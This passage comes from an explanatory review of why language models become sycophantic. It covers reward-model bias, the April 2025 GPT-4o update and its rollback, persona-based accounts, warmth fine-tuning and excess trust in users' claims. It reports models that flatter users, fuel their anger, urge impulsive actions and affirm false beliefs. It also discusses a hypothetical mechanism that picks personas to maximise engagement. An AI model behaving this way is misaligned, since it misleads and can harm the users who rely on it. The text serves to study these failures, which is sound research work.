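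Unlike the people in this study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time when used directly as judges. A developer who replaced human raters with judges like these would add a preference for sycophancy, which better human labels would correct.

The human result doesn't fit the wrong-target explanation neatly either, since choosing flattery half the time shows no preference for it. But the study tested conspicuous flattery, which people may find irritating, rather than quiet agreement with a false claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that in three sets of human preferences, the largest margins in favor of validating responses often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that extended this preference to mistaken users would be wrong about what its raters prefer, as causal Goodhart predicts.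 In that case, labeling conversations with mistaken users would help more than labeling another batch of ordinary conversations.

Better reward models have not eliminated the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models they tested, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They also tried a simple repair, which finds the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates responses with an unwanted trait from those without it, and removes it before the model computes its score. The repair reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, but they class sycophancy as resistant.

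A wrong target would produce this kind of persistence. But a complicated misreading of raters' preferences could also persist despite a better benchmark score and a simple repair, and Fein and colleagues suspect that such biases are entangled with real signs of quality. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need to increase the number of human labels while holding everything else fixed, and compare each reward model's preference for false agreement with that of its own raters.

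### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval failing as a measure in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

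OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) was more detailed and less certain about the cause. The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and new uses of user feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

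One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift.

A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose corrections score 0.5 higher than agreement on the primary signal, while agreement scores 1 point higher on the thumbs signal. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, corrections score 0.2 higher overall, so training favors correction. At 60%, agreement scores 0.1 higher and training favors agreement, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI did not disclose the real ones.

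Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process had no specific test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

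The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured thumbs ratings, among other results. Training had rewarded the model for earning those ratings, so a good score partly reflected the success of that training. Checking a proxy requires information from a source other than the proxy, and the testers' unease was the closest thing to that available here.

The problem in this episode seems to have been the choice of training target more than errors in predicting approval. People approved of the responses when they tried them, so predicting their ratings more accurately would have preserved the problem. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction changes the target, and it depends on people judging a flattering assistant more harshly later than they do at first.

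The case is limited as evidence about causes, though. OpenAI changed several things at once and the rollback reversed them together, so its success doesn't identify which change was responsible. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, which worked it out in about a week and hedged it with words like "may" and "likely". The case does establish that a model can please its users in tests and still be sycophantic enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without that signal and give both versions the same test of sycophancy.

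## Sycophancy as a trait of the character the model plays

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o had sycophantic habits such as flattering users and fueling their anger. Training may have rewarded these habits separately, but together they resemble a single character, a friend who backs you up whatever you say.

According to the persona account, a language model learns to imitate many characters, and later training leads it to play one of them as the assistant. If that character is a people-pleaser, the assistant will be sycophantic.

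### From predicting text to playing a part

A base model predicts text that people wrote, and what people write depends on who they are and what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. It has to do the same kind of tracking for speeches, forum arguments and stories about robots. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate this way.

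They credit the idea to Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both wrote about it in 2022, and to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who followed in 2023, among others. The essay by janus, "Simulators", gave simulator theory its name and its main distinction, between the network and the characters it simulates, which can be honest in one text and dishonest in the next.

Even a base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript. One early prompt contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same style. According to Marks and colleagues, the model still plays a character after fine-tuning and preference training, which refine its picture of that character, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

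### Training as evidence about a character

On this view, training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written that reply to that prompt. The strict version treats this as Bayesian updating. For a character $c$, and training examples made up of prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$,

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

The prior, $P(c)$, is the probability the base model assigns to the Assistant being character $c$. Each example multiplies it by the probability that $c$ would have written the reply in that example.

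In a simple example, the Assistant is one of two characters, a people-pleaser with probability 30% or a candid expert with probability 70%. The people-pleaser writes a warm, agreeable reply with probability 0.8 and the expert with probability 0.4, so each such reply in training doubles the odds of the people-pleaser. Three of these replies raise the odds from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of about 77%. If the people-pleaser agrees with 70% of mistaken users and the expert with 10%, the chance that the Assistant agrees with a mistaken user rises from 28% to about 56%.

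| Warm replies in training | Probability of the people-pleaser | Mistaken users the Assistant agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 28% |
| 1 | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 63% | 48% |
| 3 | 77% | 56% |

All three replies could be truthful, kind answers to people who were right. In Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification, a reward on one prompt has no effect on the answers to others. In the character account, warmth on one subject makes agreement more likely on every subject, because it is evidence about what kind of character is speaking.

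Frank replies have the opposite effect and, with these numbers, a stronger one. The people-pleaser writes a frank reply 20% of the time and the expert 60%, so each frank reply divides the odds of the people-pleaser by three. Two of them would more than cancel the three warm replies, bringing the probability of the people-pleaser down to 28%.

### Finding the trait inside the model

If a model represents characters, researchers should be able to find their traits in its internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes how Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for such traits in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted a model to show a trait, then to show its opposite, and subtracted the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. The result is a direction in the model's activity, which they call a persona vector.

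Adding the sycophancy vector while the model was writing made it fawn on the user. This shows that the vector can cause sycophancy, but not that ordinary sycophancy depends on it. The vector was also active before a sycophantic reply began, so the researchers could use it to predict such replies.

One training set contained wrong answers to mathematics problems. Models trained on it became more sycophantic, expressed more malice and made up more facts. The data didn't reward agreement, so such a reward can't explain the increase in sycophancy. The persona account offers an explanation, since a character who gets mathematics wrong may be a poor assistant in other ways. But this explanation is loose, because the same data strengthened three quite different bad traits.

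Persona vectors come from finished assistants, so they could be a product of approval training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for them earlier, in 17 saved copies of the OLMo 3 base model from different points in its training. A base model has no assistant character to instruct, so they described a fictional person, Alex, with the trait and had the model write about what Alex would do. They found a usable sycophancy direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

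That early direction was only a rough version of the later one. The earliest usable persona vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final forms, where 1 would mean the same direction. But directions from the base model still made the finished assistant more sycophantic. The main results also held in Apertus-8B, although its earliest public copy comes from 1.4% of the way through training. The model learned to represent a sycophantic character while predicting text, so approval training doesn't have to build one from nothing.

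Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that suppression of the trait was concentrated at the DPO stage. They measured suppression as a fall in how much the steering vector adds to the model's usual level of sycophancy. The vector can add less because the model is more resistant to it or because the usual level has already risen, so a fall doesn't establish that the assistant became less sycophantic. The result may therefore be compatible with the finding by Blank and colleagues that DPO made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 drop correct answers more often. The test conditions also differed, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored replies to neutral questions, while Blank and colleagues measured yielding under challenge.

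### Training a model to be warm

The persona account predicts that training a model for one trait will also produce other traits that tend to accompany it in people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this experimentally in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so the researchers expected that a model trained on warm language would also become less accurate, especially when being accurate meant contradicting the user.

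They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Nobody compared responses or trained a reward model at this stage.

The warm models made more errors on every set of test questions:

| Test | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
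|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

On average, warmth training added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate when the user just asked the question. It added 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and 11.9 when the user said they were sad. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm a false belief.

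Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one test. So something about warmth, or the language that went with it, caused the errors.

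It is less clear how much of this is sycophancy. About two-thirds of the damage appeared on plain questions, where the user had stated no belief to agree with, and a people-pleaser has no obvious reason to get those wrong. The warm character may be less careful, more like a friend chatting than a doctor giving advice, which would still be a change of persona. This explanation was found after the fact, though it covers more of the result than people-pleasing does.

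The warm rewrites also included validating language. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the content of each reply, and the researchers checked 50 of the rewrites, but a model trained to tell people that their feelings make sense may also start telling them that their beliefs do. If so, the experiment trained something close to sycophancy directly, and less of the sycophancy was a side effect of warmth.

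Ibrahim and colleagues avoided part of this problem in another test by putting their warmth instructions in the prompts of three original models instead of fine-tuning them. When users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, though the effects were weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. So at least some models already associated warmth with error before any training on the warm rewrites.

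Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this link may come from human conversation, where warmth and honesty often conflict, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because all five models had already been trained as assistants before it began. Repeating the warmth training on base models would help, because they would not show the link if it came entirely from raters.

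### Characters more and less agreeable than the assistant

If the character a model plays determines its sycophancy, changing the character should change how sycophantic the model is. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models play each of them. To measure each character's agreeableness, they had the model fill in a 40-item personality questionnaire about that character. They then sent each character 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

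In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation reached 0.87, out of a maximum of 1, in Llama 3.1 8B. Three models showed a negative correlation, and the remaining model, the smallest, agreed with everything regardless of the character it played.

The comparison with the ordinary assistant is harder to fit to the theory. In the same nine models, the average character agreed less than the assistant did without a character to play. On a scale from 0 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a character and 0.05 on average with one. More than 99% of the characters scored below the plain assistant, including very agreeable ones.

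This could mean that training has selected an assistant character more compliant than nearly anyone on the list. It could also mean that the habit of agreeing comes with the assistant role, and that any vivid character with its own opinions displaces it. Agreeableness in the ordinary sense explains the differences between characters much better than it explains why the assistant agrees so often.

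The measurements are also rough. Shah and colleagues detected agreement by matching keywords, which may work less well when the model plays a pirate or a poet than when it plays an assistant. Agreeing with an opinion also isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the character may share it.

### Is there one people-pleaser?

Inoculation prompting also tests this account, by changing what a training example implies about the character. If a prompt asks for a warm reply, even a candid expert will usually give one, so the reply is little evidence that the character is a people-pleaser. Suppose the people-pleaser complies 95% of the time and the expert 90%. Three warm replies would then raise the probability of the people-pleaser from 30% to only about 34%, compared with 77% without the request. After training, the developer removes the request and hopes that the Assistant hasn't changed.

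Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Inoculation Prompting* by training a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When each training prompt told the model that it always spoke Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

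Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sycophancy in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on conversations in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the calculation. The user was always right in the training conversations, but the fine-tuned model also confirmed wrong answers.

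Most of the added instructions that treated the user's solution as correct reduced this false agreement, including on other kinds of task, but they usually made the model slightly less accurate on the original task. Instructions to praise the user or to gush reduced praise, but most of them left false agreement unchanged or made it worse.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single people-pleaser. A candid expert would also have confirmed those answers, because they were right, so the confirmations aren't evidence of a people-pleaser. The evidence is the gushing praise, as when one training reply tells a user who has done a routine sum that their reasoning is "impeccable". Asking for praise should therefore have removed most of the evidence for a people-pleaser, and false agreement should have fallen with it.

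A simpler explanation is that the model learned to treat users' answers as correct, much as Soubki and colleagues' models learned to follow hints that were usually right. The model doesn't need to learn this if an instruction already states that the solution is correct, but a request for praise doesn't remove that need. This explanation involves trust in the prompt's contents and doesn't require the model to be playing a character.

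A result from one small model on one task can't settle the question, especially when the method is so sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method makes a behavior less common by default, but that prompts can still bring it back. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that best revived a suppressed behavior put the model in an internal state close to its state during training.

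Other evidence suggests that people-pleasing comes in several kinds. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had a Gemma 2 model respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing characters who agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that read only the replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, but a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly.

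The classifier may partly have been detecting the different instructions. When Jain and colleagues removed the instructions and left only the situations, it was still right 96.7% of the time, though the situations also differed in wording. All three types shared a strong common direction, so the model may represent something like a general people-pleaser with variations. But removing the directions they had found changed the model's behavior by less than 7%, which suggests that it has other ways of producing the same replies.

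### Forecast or hindsight

Explanations based on the model's character are easy to produce once the result is known. If warmth training had made models more accurate, researchers could have said that warm characters resemble good doctors, who listen and answer carefully. Since this kind of explanation could fit either result, it doesn't predict which one will occur. To make a prediction, researchers have to work out what a training set implies about the Assistant before they train on it.

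In research reported by Anthropic, Chen and colleagues scored real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection, by how far training on each one was predicted to move a model along the sycophancy vector. They then trained models on the highest-scoring conversations, the lowest-scoring ones and a random sample. The highest-scoring conversations produced the most sycophancy and the lowest-scoring ones the least, even after an AI filter had removed those that openly showed the trait.

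The scoring also picked out conversations that few people would have suspected, such as some requests for romantic or sexual role-play. This forecast is useful to a developer choosing training data, and it supports the claim that sycophancy is a general trait that seemingly unrelated data can strengthen. But the forecast uses only a direction in the model's activity, so it would work just as well if that direction represented a habit rather than a character.

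Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast how far a trait will spread. They fine-tuned five models to be sycophantic when giving legal or medical advice, then measured sycophancy on other topics, such as finance and sports. The rates in the two domains fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

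Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of sycophancy on the topic used in training, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate on the other topic. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ are specific to each pair of topics and stay roughly the same across models.

To test the rule, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in the new rates, compared with 67% for unsafe advice. When they restricted training to a few layers of the network, the sycophancy line was close to $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so a model that learned to flatter 60% of people asking about the law would flatter about 60% of those asking about sports.

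A change of character should produce such complete transfer, but so would learning to flatter anyone who asks for advice, if the model had no reason to treat sports differently from law. A harder test would be whether training on flattery in advice also makes a model give up correct answers when challenged. The rule also requires some sycophancy to measure first, so it can be used to predict how far the trait will spread but not which training data will produce it.

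### Why a people-pleaser?

The base model can simulate villains and pedants as easily as flatterers, so this account still has to explain why training would pick a flatterer. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to favor one. Marks and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues that places the Assistant near helpful, professional characters along a direction in the model's internal activity that the base model already had, and good professionals contradict their clients when they need to.

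Approval could make the choice. Treat the starting model's replies to a prompt as a mixture of replies by different characters, and let $m_c$ be the average weight, $e^{kr}$, that optimization at strength $k$ gives to the replies of character $c$. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then changes each character's share to

$$P_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{P(c)\,m_c}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,m_{c'}}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with approval in place of the evidence. If the people-pleaser's replies all get 0.5 more reward than the expert's, optimization at strength 4 multiplies the people-pleaser's odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. That raises its probability from 30% to 76%, almost exactly the same increase as the three warm training replies produced.

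The two accounts therefore fit together. Approval explains which character training favors, and because that character answers every prompt, the effect spreads to prompts where approval favors correction. Suppose agreement scores 1 point higher than correction on 40% of prompts and 0.5 points lower on the rest. If training could treat every prompt separately, it would make the assistant more sycophantic on the first group and less so on the second. If one character has to answer every prompt, the people-pleaser scores 0.1 points higher on average, and agreement rises on both groups.

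If playing a single sycophantic character earned slightly more reward overall, that might also explain why reinforcement learning made Shapira and colleagues' Llama model more sycophantic across the board, but nobody has shown that this happened.

The combined account also predicts that approval training will affect base models differently if they start with different probabilities for each character. In the two-character example, the same difference in reward would raise a people-pleaser that started at 5% to only 28%. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining shifted the later assistant's behavior in the same direction. Pretraining on stories about candid AI systems that correct people might therefore reduce sycophancy without any change to the preference labels.

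### What the character might leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much an assistant's character explains its behavior. They consider the strict view that fine-tuning is just Bayesian conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. Most of a finished model's internal features come from pretraining, but a small share emerge during fine-tuning. Some of these new features concern how the model responds to false information, which is when factual sycophancy occurs.

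They also describe how a model could pursue something that none of its characters wants. Training could create a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that chooses which character the model plays. In one example, a model has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play a character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In another, a developer trains the model for engagement, and the router learns to choose whichever character keeps the user interested.

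Sycophancy could work the same way. The model would play a conservative character for a conservative user and a liberal character for a liberal user. Each character would give its sincere opinion, and the product would end up agreeing with both users. Neither character would be trying to please the user, so a search for a sycophantic persona might find nothing wrong.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop. They had not noticed their model becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could become much less useful in the future.

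## Sycophancy as too much trust in what the prompt says

The small model that Wichers and colleagues trained seems to have confirmed users' wrong answers because it had learned that users' answers are usually right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad extend this idea to factual sycophancy in general. They argue that a model treats assertions in its prompt as evidence and revises its answer to fit. It has to do this to learn from a document, a search result or a correction, but it becomes sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported assertion too much weight. On this account, the model treats the user as one source among many and can be sycophantic without seeking approval.

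### A lead and a weight

Suppose a model favors answer A and the user claims that the answer is B. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the claim on the odds between them:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid \text{claim})}{P(B \mid \text{claim})} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - w, \qquad w = \ln\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid B\text{ is right})}{P(\text{claim} \mid A\text{ is right})}$$

The first term on the right is the lead that A had before the user spoke. The claim's weight, $w$, depends on how much more often the user would make this claim if B were right than if A were. The model should prefer B only if $w$ is greater than the lead.

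A model is asked a four-option question about which country produced the most rice in 2020. It gives China 90% and India 5%, so China's log-odds lead over India is ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89. The user says, "I think it was India." If users are right 60% of the time on such questions, and their mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, they name India 60% of the time when India is right and about 13% of the time when China is. The user's claim should therefore reduce China's lead by ln(0.60/0.133) ≈ 1.50. That leaves China ahead by 1.39, or 4 to 1, so the model should still answer China but lower its confidence to 77%.

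A professor who is right 90% of the time deserves a weight of 3.30. If she says the answer is India, the model should switch to it, even though she is wrong this time. A model that gives the ordinary user the same weight will switch for him too, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad consider factual sycophancy. They use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging updates and don't assume that models calculate this way.

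The formula also shows why rates of yielding can mislead. Yao and colleagues, who measured both quantities from models' answer probabilities, point out that one model may yield less often than another only because it started with a larger lead. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models yielded more often when their first answer was wrong, when the lead was presumably smaller. Appeals to authority increased yielding whether the first answer was right or wrong, as expected if they add to the claim's weight.

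### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). For each model, they took questions it answered correctly on its own from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice problems, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They used the wrong option that another model picked as most plausible, so a randomly chosen one would probably have changed fewer answers.

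The first experiment kept the claim the same and changed its source. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when it was only the user's belief. They followed it least often when it came from a neutral third party, such as a friend of the user's. The pattern also held when the claim was used to challenge an answer the model had already given. Yao and colleagues found a similar ranking of sources in base models.

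Next, the researchers described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. Even the 20% source deserved some weight, because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and guessing on those is right only 10% of the time. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its claim should get a weight of about 0.8, compared with 4.4 for the 90% source.

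Models also moved a long way toward the result of a lookup tool they had called. But most moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the same answer. The user's statements had much more influence when they described good evidence, although the model could not check that the user had run the tool.

The researchers then had the user and another source endorse different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they more often adopted the one from the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. A model that acted mainly to please the user would have adopted the user's answer more often.

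Models can also give too much weight to advice that doesn't come from a user. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. With two options, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its confidence in its own answer.

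| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it by about the right amount. These trials hid Gemma's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it much less often but still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight. The excess trust was therefore specific to opposing advice, and it occurred even though there was no user to agree with.

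### Changing who sees the answer

A user may influence a model by making a claim or by being the audience for its reply. To separate these effects, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told each model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the output and also gave them a small game. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice depended on who received the response, and the models could use that information when it affected their score.

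The test is evidence against the idea that the model works out whether the user is watching and agrees only if so. It doesn't rule out a learned habit. If preference training rewarded agreement often enough, the model may now agree whenever a user states a belief, much as a person brought up to say "thank you" may say it to a ticket machine. Approval during training would then have caused the behavior, even though no approval is available when it occurs.

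The instructions in both conditions also stated that the score depended only on factual correctness, so the experiment compared two audiences while holding the stated reward fixed. A model trying to get a high score had the same reason to be accurate in both conditions. Testing for that motive requires changing what the model believes its grader rewards, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does.

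In the first experiment, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a third party did. "I believe the answer is C" and "a friend thought the answer was C" seem about equally good evidence, so this result fits a habit of agreeing with the user somewhat better than it fits pure updating on evidence.

### How much extra weight the user gets

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this extra influence in log-odds in *BASIL*. They gave models some evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. They then added an opinion from a named third party, and finally replaced the name with "I". If a model treats the opinion only as one person's evidence, changing the name to "I" should make little difference.

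| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All of the user shifts are statistically significant. A shift of 0.62 would take a model from 50% to 65%, and one of 0.07 would take it to just under 52%. For GPT-4o mini, any third party's opinion would have produced about four-fifths of the total effect, which fits Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's account well. For the small Llama, the whole effect depends on the opinion being the user's. Nothing in these prompts gave the user special knowledge, though a user may sometimes know more than a stranger, which would justify some of the difference.

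Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion made models less rational. They had each model state the prior probability of an outcome and how likely the evidence would be if that outcome did or didn't occur, then used these estimates to calculate what the model should conclude. If the prior is 40% and the evidence is twice as likely when the outcome occurs, the model should conclude 57%. If it says 70% and the user's opinion raises that to 80%, its error grows from 13 to 23 points. But a model that first said 50% would become more accurate by moving toward the user's opinion.

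The results followed this pattern. The user's opinion increased the error of models that were already overreacting to the evidence and mostly reduced it in models that were underreacting. Part of this is arithmetic, since pushing up an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The calculation also doesn't treat the opinion itself as evidence, so giving the user's view even a small, fair weight would count against a model. The comparison with a third party is better evidence that the models shift toward the user's view more than rational updating would justify.

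This evidence contradicts the account less than it might seem to, because Shapira, Cheng and Orgad agree that the weight is excessive. The disagreement is over how much of the excess applies to any claim and how much only to the user's. Atwell and colleagues show that training can reduce the extra weight on the user's opinion while increasing the weight on other people's. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent estimates, using the same target whoever held the opinion. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The user's advantage therefore shrank partly because the model gave more weight to third parties' opinions.

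### Less yielding, less learning

If sycophancy is part of in-context updating, reducing sycophancy may also damage useful updating. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's comparison of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 suggests this can happen. Half of the suggestions in their test corrected a wrong answer. Opus yielded to users far less often than Sonnet (21% against 78%), but it also distinguished less between a bare opinion and an apparently reliable source. A credible source raised its rate by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

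Opus might simply have held its answers more firmly. To rule out differences between models, the researchers gave individual models instructions against sycophancy, and steered the internal activity of the open ones. As a model yielded less to users, it also yielded less to credible sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open models. The instructions mentioned only the user, but in most of these prompts the user was reporting what the professor or textbook had said. A model told to question the user's claims could reasonably have questioned those reports too.

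Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used DPO to teach small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one fact-checking dataset, this made Llama 3.1 8B yield 33 points less often, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received good evidence. On a set of trivia questions, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence. Training on both goals together still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though some models did learn both.

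### Removing parameters from open models

Correlated behaviors can have separate causes, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also intervened inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had yielded to a user. They then estimated how much less likely those replies would become if they set each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. They excluded parameters that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the rest, out of billions, to zero. None of the examples used to select these parameters involved an expert, textbook or tool.

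On new questions, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 57% to 38% and Qwen's from 51% to 29%. Removing 1,000 similar parameters at random had almost no effect. General abilities changed little, and the models could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. But they also responded less to credible sources, including when those sources were right. The table shows the average shift in log-odds toward the claimed answer, before and after the removal.

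| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User, wrong | 5.6 → 3.6 | 16.4 → 9.4 |
| Credible source, wrong | 6.5 → 3.9 | 25.0 → 15.9 |
| User, right | 5.9 → 3.0 | 19.1 → 13.3 |
| Credible source, right | 6.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 18.7 |

This was a poor tradeoff for Llama, because helpful shifts fell by about half and harmful ones by a little over a third. For Qwen, harmful shifts fell more than helpful ones.

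The original Llama figures also show how much too far the trust goes. A shift of 5.6 multiplies the odds by about 270, which would be appropriate for a user who was right 99% of the time. The shift for a credible source was only slightly larger. Language models' raw answer probabilities tend to be too extreme (Qwen's shifts are too large to read as beliefs), so the true excess is probably smaller, but the gap between user and source is still narrow.

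The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples with credible sources. Of the 1,000 parameters selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy selection. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples recovered 70 to 85% of the same parameters, while a selection based on plain factual recall recovered about 1%. The two behaviors evidently rely on some of the same parameters, but far from all of them.

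### Wishes, objections and praise

Models also give way to statements that offer no evidence. In the open-model tests, some users said things like "I really want the answer to be B," which has no bearing on which answer is correct and should carry no weight. Llama still gave way 58% of the time, as often as it did to ordinary claims and doubts. Qwen gave way 74% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary claims and doubts. Removing the selected parameters reduced this as well, which suggests that they do something cruder than assess evidence, such as moving the model toward whatever answer the user seems to favor.

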